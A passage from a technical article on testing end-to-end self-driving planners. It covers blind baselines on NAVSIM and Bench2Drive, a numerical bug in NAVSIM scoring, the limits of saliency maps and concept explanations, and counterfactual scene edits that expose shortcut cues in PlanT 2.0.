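| DrivoR with a map instead of cameras | 97.9 | 96.3 | 79.2 | 86.6 |
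| MemoryDrivoR | 98.3 | 98.5 | 86.0 | 91.1 |
| DrivoR with cameras | 99.0 | 98.9 | 90.0 | 93.7 |
| Human | 100.0 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

A better planner alone added 6.5 points to the ego-status network's score. A detailed map added another 13.7, and memories helped even more, perhaps because they also indicate how busy a place usually is. MemoryDrivoR scored 91.1, beating several recent models that had cameras. With only one memory per scene, it scored 89.8. DrivoR scored 93.7 with cameras alone, and adding memories did not change its score.

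The second version of NAVSIM was meant to be harder to pass in this way. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) added a second stage, in which the model plans from computer-generated views around the place where the human driver was four seconds later. Views close to where the model's first plan ended count most. Other vehicles now react to the car, and the score takes traffic lights into account.

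MemoryDrivoR scored 45.0 on this version, and DrivoR scored 28.3 without cameras, 40.8 with a map and 46.7 with cameras. Löwens and colleagues trained the copy of DrivoR that scored 46.7 themselves. A DrivoR entry on the public leaderboard had reached 54.5 by March 2026, so cameras, used as well as possible, may add more than the 1.7 points that separate DrivoR with cameras from MemoryDrivoR here.

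### Why the starting speed reveals a stop

Löwens and colleagues looked at scenes in which MemoryDrivoR, which has no view of the traffic, had correctly stopped at a crossing or a red light. In most of them, the recorded car was already braking when the scene began. The model combined that signal with a memory of the crossing ahead and continued to brake. It often avoided the car in front in a similar way, and the version without memories did about as well at this.

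The human driver saw the traffic and reacted to it, which affected the car's speed and acceleration. A "blind" model therefore still receives indirect information about the current scene, much like the network whose input included the dashboard brake light. This information is especially useful on NAVSIM because the model plans only once, for four seconds, and many braking manoeuvres already under way will last for most of that time.

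MemoryDrivoR also drives cautiously where traffic is usually dense, and the scoring formula makes this worthwhile. A plan with full marks for everything except progress scores 11.5/12 (96%) at 90% progress and 10/12 (83%) at 60% progress. A collision with another road user reduces the score to zero. Going slowly therefore gives a higher expected score whenever the faster plan has more than about a 13% chance of a collision. A model that has learned that a street is usually crowded can slow down there without seeing the current traffic.

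The component scores fit this explanation. MemoryDrivoR scored 4.0 points lower than DrivoR on progress but only 0.7 lower on collisions. Wang and colleagues found that progress predicted Bench2Drive scores better than any other component of the NAVSIM score, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The correlation for the collision component was only 0.45, because nearly all models score close to the maximum on it.

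Wang and colleagues found a strong correlation between overall NAVSIM and Bench2Drive scores in ordinary camera models. The correlation need not hold for a model that can't see the traffic, and MemoryDrivoR is a clear exception, scoring 91.1 on one benchmark and 34.7 on the other.

### Results on other benchmarks

Löwens and colleagues repeated the comparison on Bench2Drive and on two simulators that recreate real streets, RealEngine and HUGSIM. The last column divides MemoryDrivoR's score by that of DrivoR with cameras. These ratios are only roughly comparable across tests because the scoring rules differ.

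| Test | No camera | Memories | Cameras | Memories ÷ cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealEngine, open loop | 65.6 | 87.1 | 86.6 | 101% |
| NAVSIM, first version | 72.9 | 91.1 | 93.7 | 97% |
| NAVSIM, second version | 28.3 | 45.0 | 46.7 | 96% |
| HUGSIM | 29.1 | 32.2 | 36.4 | 88% |
| RealEngine, closed loop | 55.1 | 72.3 | 88.2 | 82% |
| RealEngine, two copies of the model interacting | 51.9 | 43.4 | 63.9 | 68% |
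| Bench2Drive | 11.6 | 34.7 | 61.0 | 57% |
| RealEngine, extra road users inserted | 39.2 | 28.1 | 53.8 | 52% |

Every Bench2Drive route starts with the car standing still, so the initial speed provides no information. MemoryDrivoR completed 21 of the 220 routes without an infraction. These included all five routes where a vehicle joins a motorway from a slip road, because the model always slowed down before the junction and there was little other traffic. On the 30 routes with pedestrians or cyclists, its driving score was 28.2, against 64.5 for DrivoR with cameras. MemoryDrivoR fell further behind in avoiding collisions the longer the cars drove.

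RealEngine provides the cleanest evidence about the starting speed, because its open-loop and closed-loop tests used the same 14 NAVSIM scenes and the same short duration. In closed loop, the model receives the recorded speed and acceleration only for its first plan. After that, it receives the speed and acceleration produced by its own driving. From open loop to closed loop, MemoryDrivoR's score fell from 87.1 to 72.3, while the score for DrivoR with cameras rose from 86.6 to 88.2. The sample is small, but the drop is what one would expect if MemoryDrivoR had been depending on the human driver's reactions.

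In another 21 tests, RealEngine inserted road users who were not in the original recording. The memories and initial speed contained no information about them, and MemoryDrivoR did worse than DrivoR did with no view. Memories of a clear road may make a model more likely to drive on, though Löwens and colleagues report only that collisions caused most of the drop in score. DrivoR with cameras also failed often, scoring only 53.8.

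The gap between the blind and sighted models was small on HUGSIM, even though HUGSIM runs in closed loop for up to 56 seconds. Its 87 scenarios come from only 12 routes, most of them straight, and Löwens and colleagues suggest that the scenarios require little interaction. The camera model, DrivoR, may also have been weak. It had not trained on these scenes and scored 18.0 in the medium-difficulty scenarios, while UniAD, which had trained on nuScenes, scored 46.4. A small gap can therefore mean that the test is undemanding or that the sighted model is poor.

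### Testing whether the camera model had memorised places

In both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, many of the same places appear in the training and test data. DrivoR might therefore have memorised how people drive at particular places, without needing a memory bank. Holtz and colleagues had suspected something similar when masking the edges of their planner's map improved its performance.

Löwens and colleagues checked this with a geographical split, which keeps the test locations out of the training data. They retrained the camera version of DrivoR without any recordings from Pittsburgh and tested it only there. For Bench2Drive, they left two of the simulated towns out of training.

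| Test location | Trained on all places | Trained without the test location |
|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh (NAVSIM, second version) | 39.0 | 42.7 |
| Towns 11 and 13 (Bench2Drive driving score) | 61.0 | 61.2 |

If memorised locations explained most of DrivoR's score, the score should have fallen sharply in both cases. Neither score fell, although each model had about 20% less training data. The unexplained gain of 3.7 points in Pittsburgh suggests that such comparisons vary by several points, so a small effect of memorisation could have gone unnoticed. The result applies only to DrivoR, and Holtz and colleagues' planner may have behaved differently.

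Testing a model in a different city from the one it was trained in doesn't make attention to traffic more necessary. The model can still read the road layout from its cameras, continue whatever the driver was doing and ignore other road users.

### What a high blind score proves

MemoryDrivoR's result shows that a planner can score 91.1 on NAVSIM without seeing the current traffic, but not that DrivoR ignores the traffic when it has cameras. DrivoR might brake because its cameras show a queue, while MemoryDrivoR brakes in the same scene because the car was already slowing down, and both would get the same score.

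The RealEngine results show how wrong the stronger conclusion could be. The same two trained models were 2.6 points apart on NAVSIM but 25.7 points apart on RealEngine with inserted road users. DrivoR was evidently using something in the current images, and NAVSIM had barely tested this.

Finding out what a sighted model relies on requires changing that model's own inputs. Li and colleagues took a trained VAD model that received ego status and replaced all its camera images with blank ones. The model could no longer detect any objects, but its average distance from the recorded path rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. This is direct evidence that it made little use of its cameras to match the human's path on nuScenes. It did make some use of them, since its collision rate rose from 0.33% to 0.54% and its rate of road-edge crossings from 2.47% to 3.71%.

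A low blind score is weaker evidence than a high one, because someone may later build a better blind model. A blind model reached 91.1 on NAVSIM in 2026, two years after the gap between a blind score of 66 and a sighted score of 84 had seemed to show that the benchmark required a view of the scene.

Small design choices can also make a blind model score lower than it could. On Bench2Drive, the blind versions of DrivoR often stayed parked because their internal scoring favoured stationary paths. Löwens and colleagues made them choose the path with the most predicted progress instead, which raised the driving score from 0.5 to 11.6 without memories and from 26.6 to 34.7 with them. Neither version received target points, and the program without sensors mentioned earlier scored higher than both just by driving towards those points. A fair blind baseline should therefore receive the same route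 information as the model it is testing.

### Test designs that widen the gap

The gap in score between a model with no view and one with cameras depends on both how well the second model reads the road layout and how well it responds to traffic. A benchmark designer could therefore widen the gap just by choosing streets with more bends. The gap between a model with memories and one with cameras is a better measure of how well a model responds to traffic, because both models know the layout. The results above suggest several ways to widen this second gap.

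It helps to start the test before the driver reacts. Bench2Drive does this by starting from a standstill. With real recordings, one could select moments when the car is moving steadily and the driver brakes or swerves a second or two later.

**Tests should expose the model to the results of its own decisions.** *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, notes that open-loop tests cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or recovery from mistakes. NAVSIM's second stage only partly addresses these gaps. Cao and colleagues took the speed and recent motion for each generated view from human driving and discarded starting positions that already broke the main rules, so the model never has to deal with the results of its own bad plan.

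One way to improve the test is to add road users that the place and the starting speed do not predict, which produced the widest gap in the table. HUGSIM's small gap shows that a long closed-loop test is not enough if the car rarely has to respond to anyone.

Reporting results by type of interaction helps show where the gap is largest. On Bench2Drive, the gap was 36.3 points for pedestrians and cyclists but only 11.4 for merging and lane changes. On NAVSIM, a breakdown revealed no hidden group of demanding scenes. The largest gap on the first version of NAVSIM was 2.7 points, for scenes with a vehicle ahead.

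Designers could also run a strong blind model on every candidate scene and mark those it passes. This would catch the continued-braking scenes that NAVSIM's constant-speed filter misses. The benchmark should still include some of the marked scenes, because a good driver must also handle ordinary situations, but a separate score for the scenes the blind model fails would better measure how models respond to traffic.

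### Using a blind driver to check the scoring software

Testing a driving program that ignores traffic can also reveal errors in the benchmark's software. *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests a program that drives straight ahead as if the road were empty. The program scored 79.6 on all 12,146 scenes of the original test set, using only the first stage of NAVSIM version 2.2, while a replay of the human's driving scored 74.0.

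The cause was numerical instability in the step that recalculates a plan's speeds from its positions before simulation. The instability occurred on the researchers' machine with the library versions in the published instructions. In one example, the calculation gave a starting speed of −491 m/s instead of about 12.5 m/s. The simulated cars ended up kilometres from the road.

That alone would have given every model a score near zero. But NAVSIM's second version ignores a violation if the human driver committed it in the same scene, so that a model isn't penalised for actions such as briefly crossing into the opposite lane to pass an obstacle. The same faulty calculation put the human's path off the road too, so the software ignored nearly all failures to stay on the road, keep to the lane or drive in the right direction.

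Wei and colleagues confirmed this on 450 scenes by changing one part at a time. When they used a stable calculation method and kept the forgiveness rule on, the blind program scored 43.9 and the human replay scored 62.8. When they kept the original method but used different library versions, the blind program scored 12.5 and the human replay scored 98.8.

The fault probably does not explain MemoryDrivoR's results. NAVSIM's first version has no such forgiveness rule. On the second version's two-stage test, the faulty setup gave a published model's plans a score of zero instead of about 41.7, but Löwens and colleagues obtained plausible scores for all their models.

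Cao and colleagues had already warned that library versions can change the scores, and they discourage using the newer score on the original test set without the second stage. Published results seldom list the numerical libraries used, so Wei and colleagues could not determine how many results were affected. They recommend reporting the library versions, the share of violations that the software did not penalise, and the score of a blind driver.

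## Finding what the network responds to with saliency maps and concept explanations

A blind baseline shows how much of a benchmark's score depends on the camera, but not which cues a particular camera model uses. To find those cues, engineers often start by computing a saliency map, which marks the parts of the camera image that most influence the model's output. The map can suggest which cues to test, but it rarely shows conclusively whether the model depends on one of them.

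### How VisualBackProp draws a map

The PilotNet team built its own saliency method, which Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016) described in *VisualBackProp*. PilotNet has five convolutional layers. Each slides small filters across its input and produces feature maps, grids of numbers that show how strongly each filter responded at each position. Three further layers turn the last feature maps into a steering value.

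Early feature maps are sharp but respond to almost every edge in the image. Deeper ones are coarser but contain less irrelevant detail. VisualBackProp combines them in five steps:

1. Average all the feature maps within each convolutional layer, which leaves one grid per layer.
2. Enlarge the deepest grid to the size of the one before it, by spreading each value over the area that its filter covered.
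3. Multiply the two grids cell by cell.
4. Enlarge the result, multiply it by the next grid, and continue until it has the size of the camera image.
5. Rescale the values to run from 0 to 1.

Suppose the deepest grid has two cells, with values 0 and 3, and the one before it has four, with values 5, 1, 2 and 4. Enlarging the deepest grid to four cells gives 0, 0, 3, 3. Multiplying the two grids cell by cell gives 0, 0, 6, 12, which rescales to 0, 0, 0.5, 1. The early response of 5 disappears because the deeper layer did not respond there.

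A map took 2 milliseconds to compute, so the method can run in a moving car. Bojarski and colleagues also used it to follow a similar network through training on 190,000 road images. The highlighted area gradually settled on the lane markings. In two successive test frames, the left lane marking disappeared and the highlight moved to the right one. In another image, the map highlighted other cars instead of the lane markings. Following other cars may be a reasonable way to find the lane, but it could also be a shortcut that fails when the car ahead turns off.

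The mathematics shows what such a map leaves out. Bojarski and colleagues define the contribution of a pixel X to the last convolutional layer as

φ(X) = γ(X) · Σ_P Π_{e∈P} w_e · a_e / (a_e + b_e),

where γ(X) is the pixel's value and the sum covers every path P through the network from that pixel. For each connection e on the path, w_e is its learned weight, and a_e and b_e are the activation and bias of the neuron it leads to. They prove that VisualBackProp instead computes

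φ_VBP(X) = c · γ(X) · Σ_P Π_{e∈P} a_e,

with a constant c that is the same for all pixels. The learned weights are missing from the second formula. Bojarski and colleagues argue that this makes little difference when the filters are small. But weights can be negative, so one region may push the steering against another, and the map would not show it.

Neither formula includes the three layers that produce the steering value, so replacing those layers with random ones would not change the map. The map therefore shows which regions produced strong features, but only a further test can show whether the steering depends on them.

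The rescaling in the last step can also mislead, because the brightest region always gets the value 1, however little the image affects the output. This is harmless in PilotNet, whose only input was the image. But if a model also receives speed, its map could clearly highlight the road even when its output depends mostly on speed.

### Shifting the highlighted pixels

In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (2017), Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues applied the method to PilotNet. The maps highlighted lane markings and the lower edges of cars, but not a line painted across the road at a crossing. On a street without lane markings, they highlighted the parked cars, and elsewhere the grass at the edge of the road. They also highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle of a kind that was probably not in the training data.

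The engineers then tested whether these regions controlled the steering. They divided each image into the highlighted pixels, plus a 30-pixel margin, and the background. They moved one group of pixels sideways, kept the other in place, and recorded the change in steering. Across 200 images, moving the highlighted group produced a median change nearly as large as moving the whole image did, and the change grew in proportion to the shift. Moving only the background had a much smaller effect.

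This is good evidence that the highlighted regions together contained most of what PilotNet used to steer, though the wide margin weakens it somewhat. PilotNet's input was only about 65 pixels high, so a single highlighted pixel halfway up would grow into a patch 61 pixels tall, and the "highlighted" group may have included much of the road and verge. The margin does have a justification, since each neuron in the last convolutional layer receives information from a patch of about that size.

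The test also can't separate cues that move together. Suppose the map highlights both the road and the rail for the guard-rail network from earlier, which had a weight of 0.16 on the road and 0.80 on the rail. Raising both readings by one unit changes the steering by 0.96, as much as shifting the whole image does, so the network passes. A network that ignored the rail and gave the road a weight of 0.80 would also pass, because its steering would change by 0.80 whether the highlighted regions or the whole image moved. Moving the rail alone would distinguish the two networks, since it would change the steering by 0.80 in the first and not at all in the second.

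Bojarski and colleagues list roadside bushes among the useful cues that PilotNet learned without being told to look for them. Where bushes grow up to the tarmac, they mark its edge, and a human driver might use them on an unmarked lane. But the network may have learned only that bushes on the training roads stood at a certain distance from the correct path. It would then steer wrongly where the hedge curves away around a lay-by. The saliency map would look the same whichever the network had learned. The pixel-shift test would also give the same result, because it moved the bushes and the road edge together.

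A saliency map would have been even less help in detecting PilotNet's later shortcut, its use of the distortion in artificially shifted images. Even if the map had highlighted a lamp post, it would not have shown that the network was using the post's tilt.

### Attention that does not affect the steering

Some networks compute a kind of saliency map as part of their operation. Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, built a steering network that divides each image into a grid of 10 by 20 cells. The network computes an attention weight α_i for each cell i, and the 200 weights add up to 1. It multiplies each cell's features by the cell's weight before passing them on, so cells with tiny weights have little influence. Adding attention did not make the steering less accurate on recordings from Comma.ai, where the average error was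 between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees, depending on a training setting, compared with 2.54 for a similar network without attention.

A high weight lets a cell's features through, but later layers may still not use them. Kim and Canny give foliage as an example. Road signs often stand among trees, so the network has to pass that part of the image to later layers before they can rule out a sign.

To find out which regions mattered, they drew 500 random points from each attention map, with more points where the weights were high, and used a clustering program to group nearby points into regions. They then blacked out one region at a time in the camera image and ran the network again. 62% of the attended regions had no effect on the result in the Comma.ai recordings, and 58% had no effect in an hour of motorway driving from a second source.

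Kim and Canny use "spurious" for attended regions that do not affect the steering, which is almost the opposite of a spurious cue as defined earlier. A network that attends to a tree without steering by it is not using the tree as a shortcut. If it did steer by the tree, blacking the tree out would change the steering, and their method would keep the tree in the final map as a true cause. The method can therefore show which regions a network uses, but not which of those are spurious cues in the earlier sense.

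A region can also appear unused when the network does rely on it. If the left and right lane markings carry the same information, blacking out either one may change little because the other remains. Covering related regions together as well as separately can help reveal this reliance. Conversely, a black patch can make an unused region seem important, because the patch is unlike anything in the training data and may itself disturb the steering.

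Kim and Canny describe the test in some places as measuring a change in the output and in others as measuring a loss of accuracy. A search for shortcuts should record the change in output, because covering a harmful cue might change the steering a great deal and make it more accurate.

Attention maps can also be too broad to be useful. *Attentional Bottleneck* (Kim and Bansal, 2020) added ordinary attention to ChauffeurNet, a planner that receives a top-down drawing of the road and traffic instead of camera images. The maps were vague and covered nearly everything that might matter, and accuracy fell. Kim and Bansal then compressed the attended features into a short list of numbers, the bottleneck, which had room only for the most useful information. The new maps highlighted a few specific vehicles, and accuracy improved slightly.

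However, the lanes, crossings and other dense road information bypassed the bottleneck to reach the planner. A saliency map that highlights a single car therefore shows what came through the bottleneck, but not how much the planner relied on the rest. Kim and Bansal consider this separation infeasible for camera images, in which nearby pixels mix road and traffic.

### A plausible map from a network that steers badly

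A study of left-hand driving shows the risk of judging a network by its saliency map. In *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering*, Mehraban, Glaser and colleagues (2025) tried to adapt PilotNet from American to Australian roads. They trained four versions and tested them on motorway recordings from Queensland. They trained two versions only on American images, one with the images as recorded and one with the images mirrored to look like left-hand traffic. The other two started from these and were trained further on Australian images.

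They computed saliency with Integrated Gradients, which changes a blank image into the real one in small steps and adds up how strongly the output responds to each pixel along the way. They divided each image at the lane markings and calculated the share of saliency to the left of the lane, inside it and to the right. Left-hand traffic keeps close to the left edge of the road, so they expected a well-adapted network to have more saliency there.

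| Training | Mean squared steering error | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American images | 343.59 | 25% | 42% | 33% |
| Mirrored American images | 930.03 | 75% | 21% | 4% |
| American, then Australian | 4.17 | 41% | 48% | 10% |
| Mirrored American, then Australian | 3.51 | 53% | 27% | 19% |

The network trained only on mirrored images had by far the most saliency on the left and by far the worst steering, with a typical error of about 30 degrees. Ranking the four networks by their saliency maps would have put this one first. The mirrored version of ResNet, a deeper network, showed the same pattern, with 65% of its saliency on the left and an error of 824.

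Mehraban and colleagues suggest that the network learned wrong associations from mirrored signs and other reversed details. Its predictions also tended to go the wrong way, falling by 0.47 degrees for each extra degree of human steering. This would happen if the mirrored images had kept their original steering angles, and the paper mentions mirroring the images but does not mention reversing the angles. In either case, the saliency map could not have revealed the problem, because the left edge can have the same saliency whether a network steers towards it or away from it.

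The two networks with extra Australian training steered much better. Of the two, the one that started from mirrored images had more saliency on the left and a 16% lower error. This result fits the researchers' view that mirroring helps as preparation, but it is weak evidence that the saliency explains the improvement, since the same measure failed badly for the other mirrored network.

Mehraban and colleagues also left out the sky, trees and surrounding objects when they analysed saliency within the road area. That suits a study of lane-keeping, but someone looking for spurious cues should start with the saliency outside the road, which all four networks had.

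### Putting named concepts inside the planner

A saliency map can highlight a parked van without showing whether the model treats it as an obstacle, a road edge or a sign of a busy street. Concept explanations try to supply this information. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2026) tests them on a real car. Its method, the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), makes a planner base its choice of path on a short list of named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist".

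The planner came from Motional, a self-driving car company. It is not an end-to-end driving model as defined earlier, because a separate perception system gives it a list of objects. It had trained on 80 hours of expert driving and works as follows:

1. A generator proposes 146 possible paths.
2. An encoder turns the scene and each path i into a list of features, z_i.
3. A final layer R gives each path a score, r_i = R(z_i), which is higher for paths that resemble human driving.
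4. The car follows the path with the highest score.

CW-Net replaces the final layer with two new parts. A classifier C converts the features into concept values, c_i = C(z_i), and a new scoring layer R′ receives only those values, r′_i = R′(c_i). Kenny and colleagues froze the rest of the planner and trained both parts together, minimising

L = ½ (L_concept + L_path).

The first term penalises wrong concept labels, and the second penalises paths that differ from the original planner's. One version used 500,000 labelled scenes and eight concepts, and another used three million scenes and ten concepts.

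Driving performance in simulation changed by less than 1%, but when the classifier reported a concept, it was right only 23% of the time on average. It caught 77% of the cases in which a concept applied. It recognised slow driving well but had almost no success with cyclists.

Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful because the scoring layer receives only the concept values. This is an advantage over a saliency map or a written explanation produced after the decision. The design guarantees that the decision depends on those eight or ten values, but not that each value measures the concept it is named after.

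The concept "intersection", for example, describes the scene, so its correct label should be the same for all 146 paths. A value shared by every path does little to help choose between them. The scoring layer must therefore use differences between the paths' concept values, and the labels may do little to determine what those differences mean. That could explain why the planner drives as well as before with such inaccurate concepts.

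### The cone and the cyclist

Kenny and colleagues put CW-Net in a real car with a safety driver on a private track. In one of the unplanned surprises, the car kept stopping at one spot beside a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. But the display showed the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" rising shortly before each stop, although there was no vehicle ahead. When the team removed the cone, the car stopped again at the same place, with a similar pattern of speed and concept values.

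Removing the cone showed that the car didn't need it to stop there. This is stronger evidence than a highlighted image, though the display prompted the team to look for another explanation. It is still unclear why the planner responded as if a vehicle were ahead. The cause could have been another object, the shape of the track or a false detection. The concept value depends on the path as well as the scene, so a high value may partly describe the stopping path. A more direct test would be to hold that value low and see whether the planner still planned to stop.

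The car also stopped near a zone for picking up passengers. The driver blamed the zone, while the display showed "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car away from some parked vehicles, the value for that concept fell and the car drove on. This is weaker evidence, because moving the car also changed its position relative to everything else. The team was also using a simpler variant of CW-Net here, whose concept values did not influence the decision, so the guarantee of faithfulness did not apply.

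The cyclist case is more worrying because the car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, yet the value for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this and began switching on self-driving at lower speeds. A later analysis found that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but nobody had configured the planner to receive information about cyclists. The planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate emergency system had applied the brakes.

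This planner would have passed a closed-loop test that recorded only collisions. Testers should therefore log which part of the system commanded each stop. The low concept value alone could not have proved the fault, because the classifier hardly ever recognised cyclists correctly. The low value gave the driver a reason for caution, and the engineers established the cause by checking the planner's inputs and paths.

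These failures are weak evidence of how often Motional's current cars make such mistakes. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), the company's own account, describes the planner as an earlier experimental version with notable gaps.

### Whether the explanations helped people

Kenny and colleagues also tested whether the display helped people understand the car. In a first study, nine Motional drivers and engineers and 30 members of the public watched recordings of the three track cases. Participants chose between two reasons for the car's behaviour and predicted what it would do if, for example, the cone were removed. They then watched the same recordings with the concept display and answered again.

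With the display, eight of the nine experts and 27 of the 30 others improved, either by switching to the right reason or just by adjusting their confidence appropriately. The study had no control group, and participants chose between only two reasons, so a display reading "approaching stopped vehicle" nearly gave away the answer.

The second study was better controlled. The researchers recruited 100 people and analysed the answers of 99. Of these, 51 saw the concepts and 48 saw the car's speed and steering instead. Each watched six clips of surprising behaviour and six of ordinary behaviour from public roads in Las Vegas. The table shows the difference between the groups' average scores, divided by the spread of individual scores. A positive number means the concept group did better.

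| Task | Surprising clips | Ordinary clips |
|---|---|---|
| Identify what the planner had as input | 1.29 | 0.09 |
| Explain the car's behaviour | 1.00 | −0.51 |
| Predict what it would do in a changed situation | 0.61 | −0.14 |

The benefit in surprising situations was large, though smallest for prediction, which matters most to someone who may have to take over. For ordinary clips, Kenny and colleagues report no significant harm after correcting for multiple comparisons. But with groups of this size, a difference of −0.51 would have been significant as the only comparison. The display may have led some people to look for unusual reasons behind normal driving.

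For safety, a human drove in all the Las Vegas clips while CW-Net ran in the background. The researchers chose moments when the human's driving resembled the planner's behaviour on the track. The study therefore shows that people can learn from the display how such a planner tends to behave, but not that the concepts caused the braking they saw.

### Causes without a name

CW-Net can report only the concepts that its designers named and labelled. Neither list included cones, fences or buildings. If a fence had made the planner stop, the display would have shown whichever named concept the fence activated, or none at all. Kenny and colleagues propose a larger set of concepts, perhaps found by a program without labels, although someone would then have to work out what each concept meant.

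They also expect the method to work on end-to-end driving models, but did not test it on one. The problem of unnamed causes would probably be worse there, because camera images contain shadows, shopfronts and lens distortions that never appear in a list of objects. Adding the artefacts found in the dataset as concepts would partly remedy this. An engineer who knows that the expert often braked near a certain row of trees could label those scenes and check whether the new concept rises before the car brakes. A rise would still not prove that the trees caused the braking.

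## Changing one thing in the scene and watching the response

When Kenny and colleagues removed a traffic cone from the test track, the car still stopped at the same spot. This was a counterfactual test, which compares a model's outputs on two scenes that differ in one chosen respect. This kind of test works for any cue that someone can change, including fences and shopfronts that have no label in a concept display.

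### How to run the test

1. Choose one suspected cue, such as a regularity that turned up in the dataset checks.
2. Write down what a sound driver would do once the cue has changed.
3. Change the cue and leave everything else as it was.
4. Run the model on both scenes and record how much its planned path and speed change.
5. Repeat with the opposite kind of change. After an irrelevant change, such as removing a shopfront, the output should hold. After a relevant one, such as putting a pedestrian in the road in front of the same shopfront, it should move.

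The two results need reading together:

| Irrelevant change | Relevant change | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Output holds | Output moves | Sound response, at least to these two changes |
| Output moves | Output moves | The model uses the cue as well as the road |
| Output holds | Output holds | The model responds to neither |
| Output moves | Output holds | The model uses the cue instead of the road |

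Some models' outputs are partly random, so two runs on the same scene will differ slightly. An engineer should measure that variation before editing the scene, because a smaller change after the edit is not evidence that the edit had an effect.

Engineers should write down the response they expect before changing the scene, since almost any behaviour can look reasonable afterwards. If a car slows beside a crowd on the pavement, for example, they may disagree about whether this reflects a learned shortcut or good judgement.

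*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) classifies objects by their effect on the car's driving. An object is "active" if removing it over the previous two seconds would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or heading. It is "dormant" if it has no such effect yet but could gain one within half a second, like a pedestrian about to step off the kerb. All other objects are "distractors", and removing one should not change how the car drives.

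Applying the rule requires care. Chembu and colleagues had a language model draft the labels for 3,189 scenes, and human reviewers corrected 46% of them. In 90% of those corrections, the reviewers changed an object's type, most often from cause to distractor.

### PlanT 2.0 and the roadworks

In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) ran a series of these tests on a planner that receives no images. CARLA gives it the true position, size, orientation and speed of each relevant object, along with the route, the speed limit and a coarse road map. PlanT 2.0 learns by imitation in the same way as the end-to-end driving models defined earlier, though it is not one of them. Its training data came from PDM-Lite, the scripted expert whose braking style Zimmerlin and colleagues had adjusted.

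The model outputs a path for steering and a series of positions over the next two seconds, which set the speed. It scored 92.4 on Bench2Drive, against the expert's 97.0, so poor driving overall doesn't fully explain its failures.

An object list makes counterfactual tests easy. The researchers moved a set of roadworks by changing a few coordinates and left everything else the same. Fog and darkness also can't hide objects from the planner, so perception errors can't explain a bad path.

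Roadworks in CARLA consist of a large warning sign with cones behind it. The researchers changed them in three ways:

| Change | Sound response | PlanT 2.0's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Roadworks moved to the opposite lane | Carry on | Swerve as if they were in its own lane |
| Roadworks moved to the right, out of the way | Carry on | Swerve |
| Cones removed, sign left in the lane | Go round the sign | Drive straight at the sign |

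The planner had apparently learned to change lanes when it met cones, wherever they stood, and to ignore the sign. This rule worked in training because CARLA's roadworks hardly vary. Those in the recordings always had cones in much the same layout, and they were the only static obstacles in the planner's input apart from vehicles, so little in the training data required the planner to use the sign or the position of the cones.

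### Three more cues in the same planner

Gerstenecker and colleagues next took four scenes in which oncoming traffic prevented the car from passing an obstacle, and turned the car on the spot by increasing amounts. A good driver would wait at any angle, because the oncoming cars are still there. In all four scenes, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed once the car was turned about 10 to 15 degrees.

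PDM-Lite passes an obstacle only when the other lane is free, and the dataset contains only manoeuvres that succeeded, so in the recordings a car at that angle beside an obstacle had a clear road ahead. This is the same kind of causal confusion as with the dashboard brake light, since the angle results from the expert's decision but the planner uses it to make that decision. The training data included some artificially rotated views, which weakened the effect but did not remove it. On the road, a planner like this would be unlikely to abandon an overtaking manoeuvre if another car appeared.

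The third cue was an arrangement of parked cars. In one CARLA scenario, a parked car pulls out in front of the car driven by PlanT 2.0, which began to brake before the parked car had moved. The arrangement is unique to this scenario, so the planner could recognise it, and the early braking was not necessarily caution. The training labels also encouraged the planner to use this cue, because each label covers the next two seconds and can include braking for a car that is still parked.

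The researchers took one recorded scene and moved the planner's car closer and closer to the parked one. The planned speed fell, as it should, until the gap was 6 metres. Below that, it jumped to 36 km/h, fast enough to reach the parked car in 0.6 seconds.

The jump occurs because the moment when the parked car pulls out in CARLA depends on the speed of the approaching car. PlanT 2.0 braked early, which delayed that moment and left the planner close to a car that was still parked. The expert had never been in that position, so the recordings contained no example of what to do there.

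The fourth cue was the speed limit. PlanT 2.0 doesn't receive its own speed because that input made its driving worse in early trials, which the researchers attributed to causal confusion. They placed a pedestrian on the road ahead and changed only the speed limit, from 50 to 100 and then 120 km/h. At higher limits, the planned stopping point was closer to the pedestrian. The planner had apparently learned to estimate the car's speed from the limit, and so to allow for a longer braking distance when the limit was higher. If the car is moving slowly on a road with a high limit, the planner may stop braking or even speed up to match the expected braking pattern.

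One failure involved no spurious cue. When the car started very close to the roadworks, the planner drew its usual gentle lane change, which ran into them. The expert's lane changes were nearly identical, so the planner had memorised one shape of lane change.

### What an object list leaves open

Most of these tests used one scene or a handful, and evaluated only the plan. They show that the failures exist, but not how often they would happen in traffic.

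Gerstenecker and colleagues expect the results to hold for camera models in CARLA too, because most of the causes lie in the simulator and the expert. That is plausible, but a camera model may use the picture on the warning sign or the colour of the barrier instead of the cones. It may also fail to detect an obstacle, an error PlanT 2.0 can't make.

A camera can also help by showing obstacles that a model's object list leaves out. On some narrow roads in CARLA, oncoming cars stray into the lane and a fence limits the room to avoid them. PlanT 2.0 repeatedly hit the fence because its object list didn't include fences.

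### Fail2Drive: pairs of routes

The same team later built a closed-loop test that camera models can take. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, created 100 pairs of CARLA routes, which average 219 metres in length. Both routes in a pair use the same stretch of road and the same traffic, and the second introduces one change. The changes fall into 17 classes, which form four groups:

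- **Irrelevant additions** include roadworks beside the road, a crowd on the pavement and a picture of a child on a bus stop.
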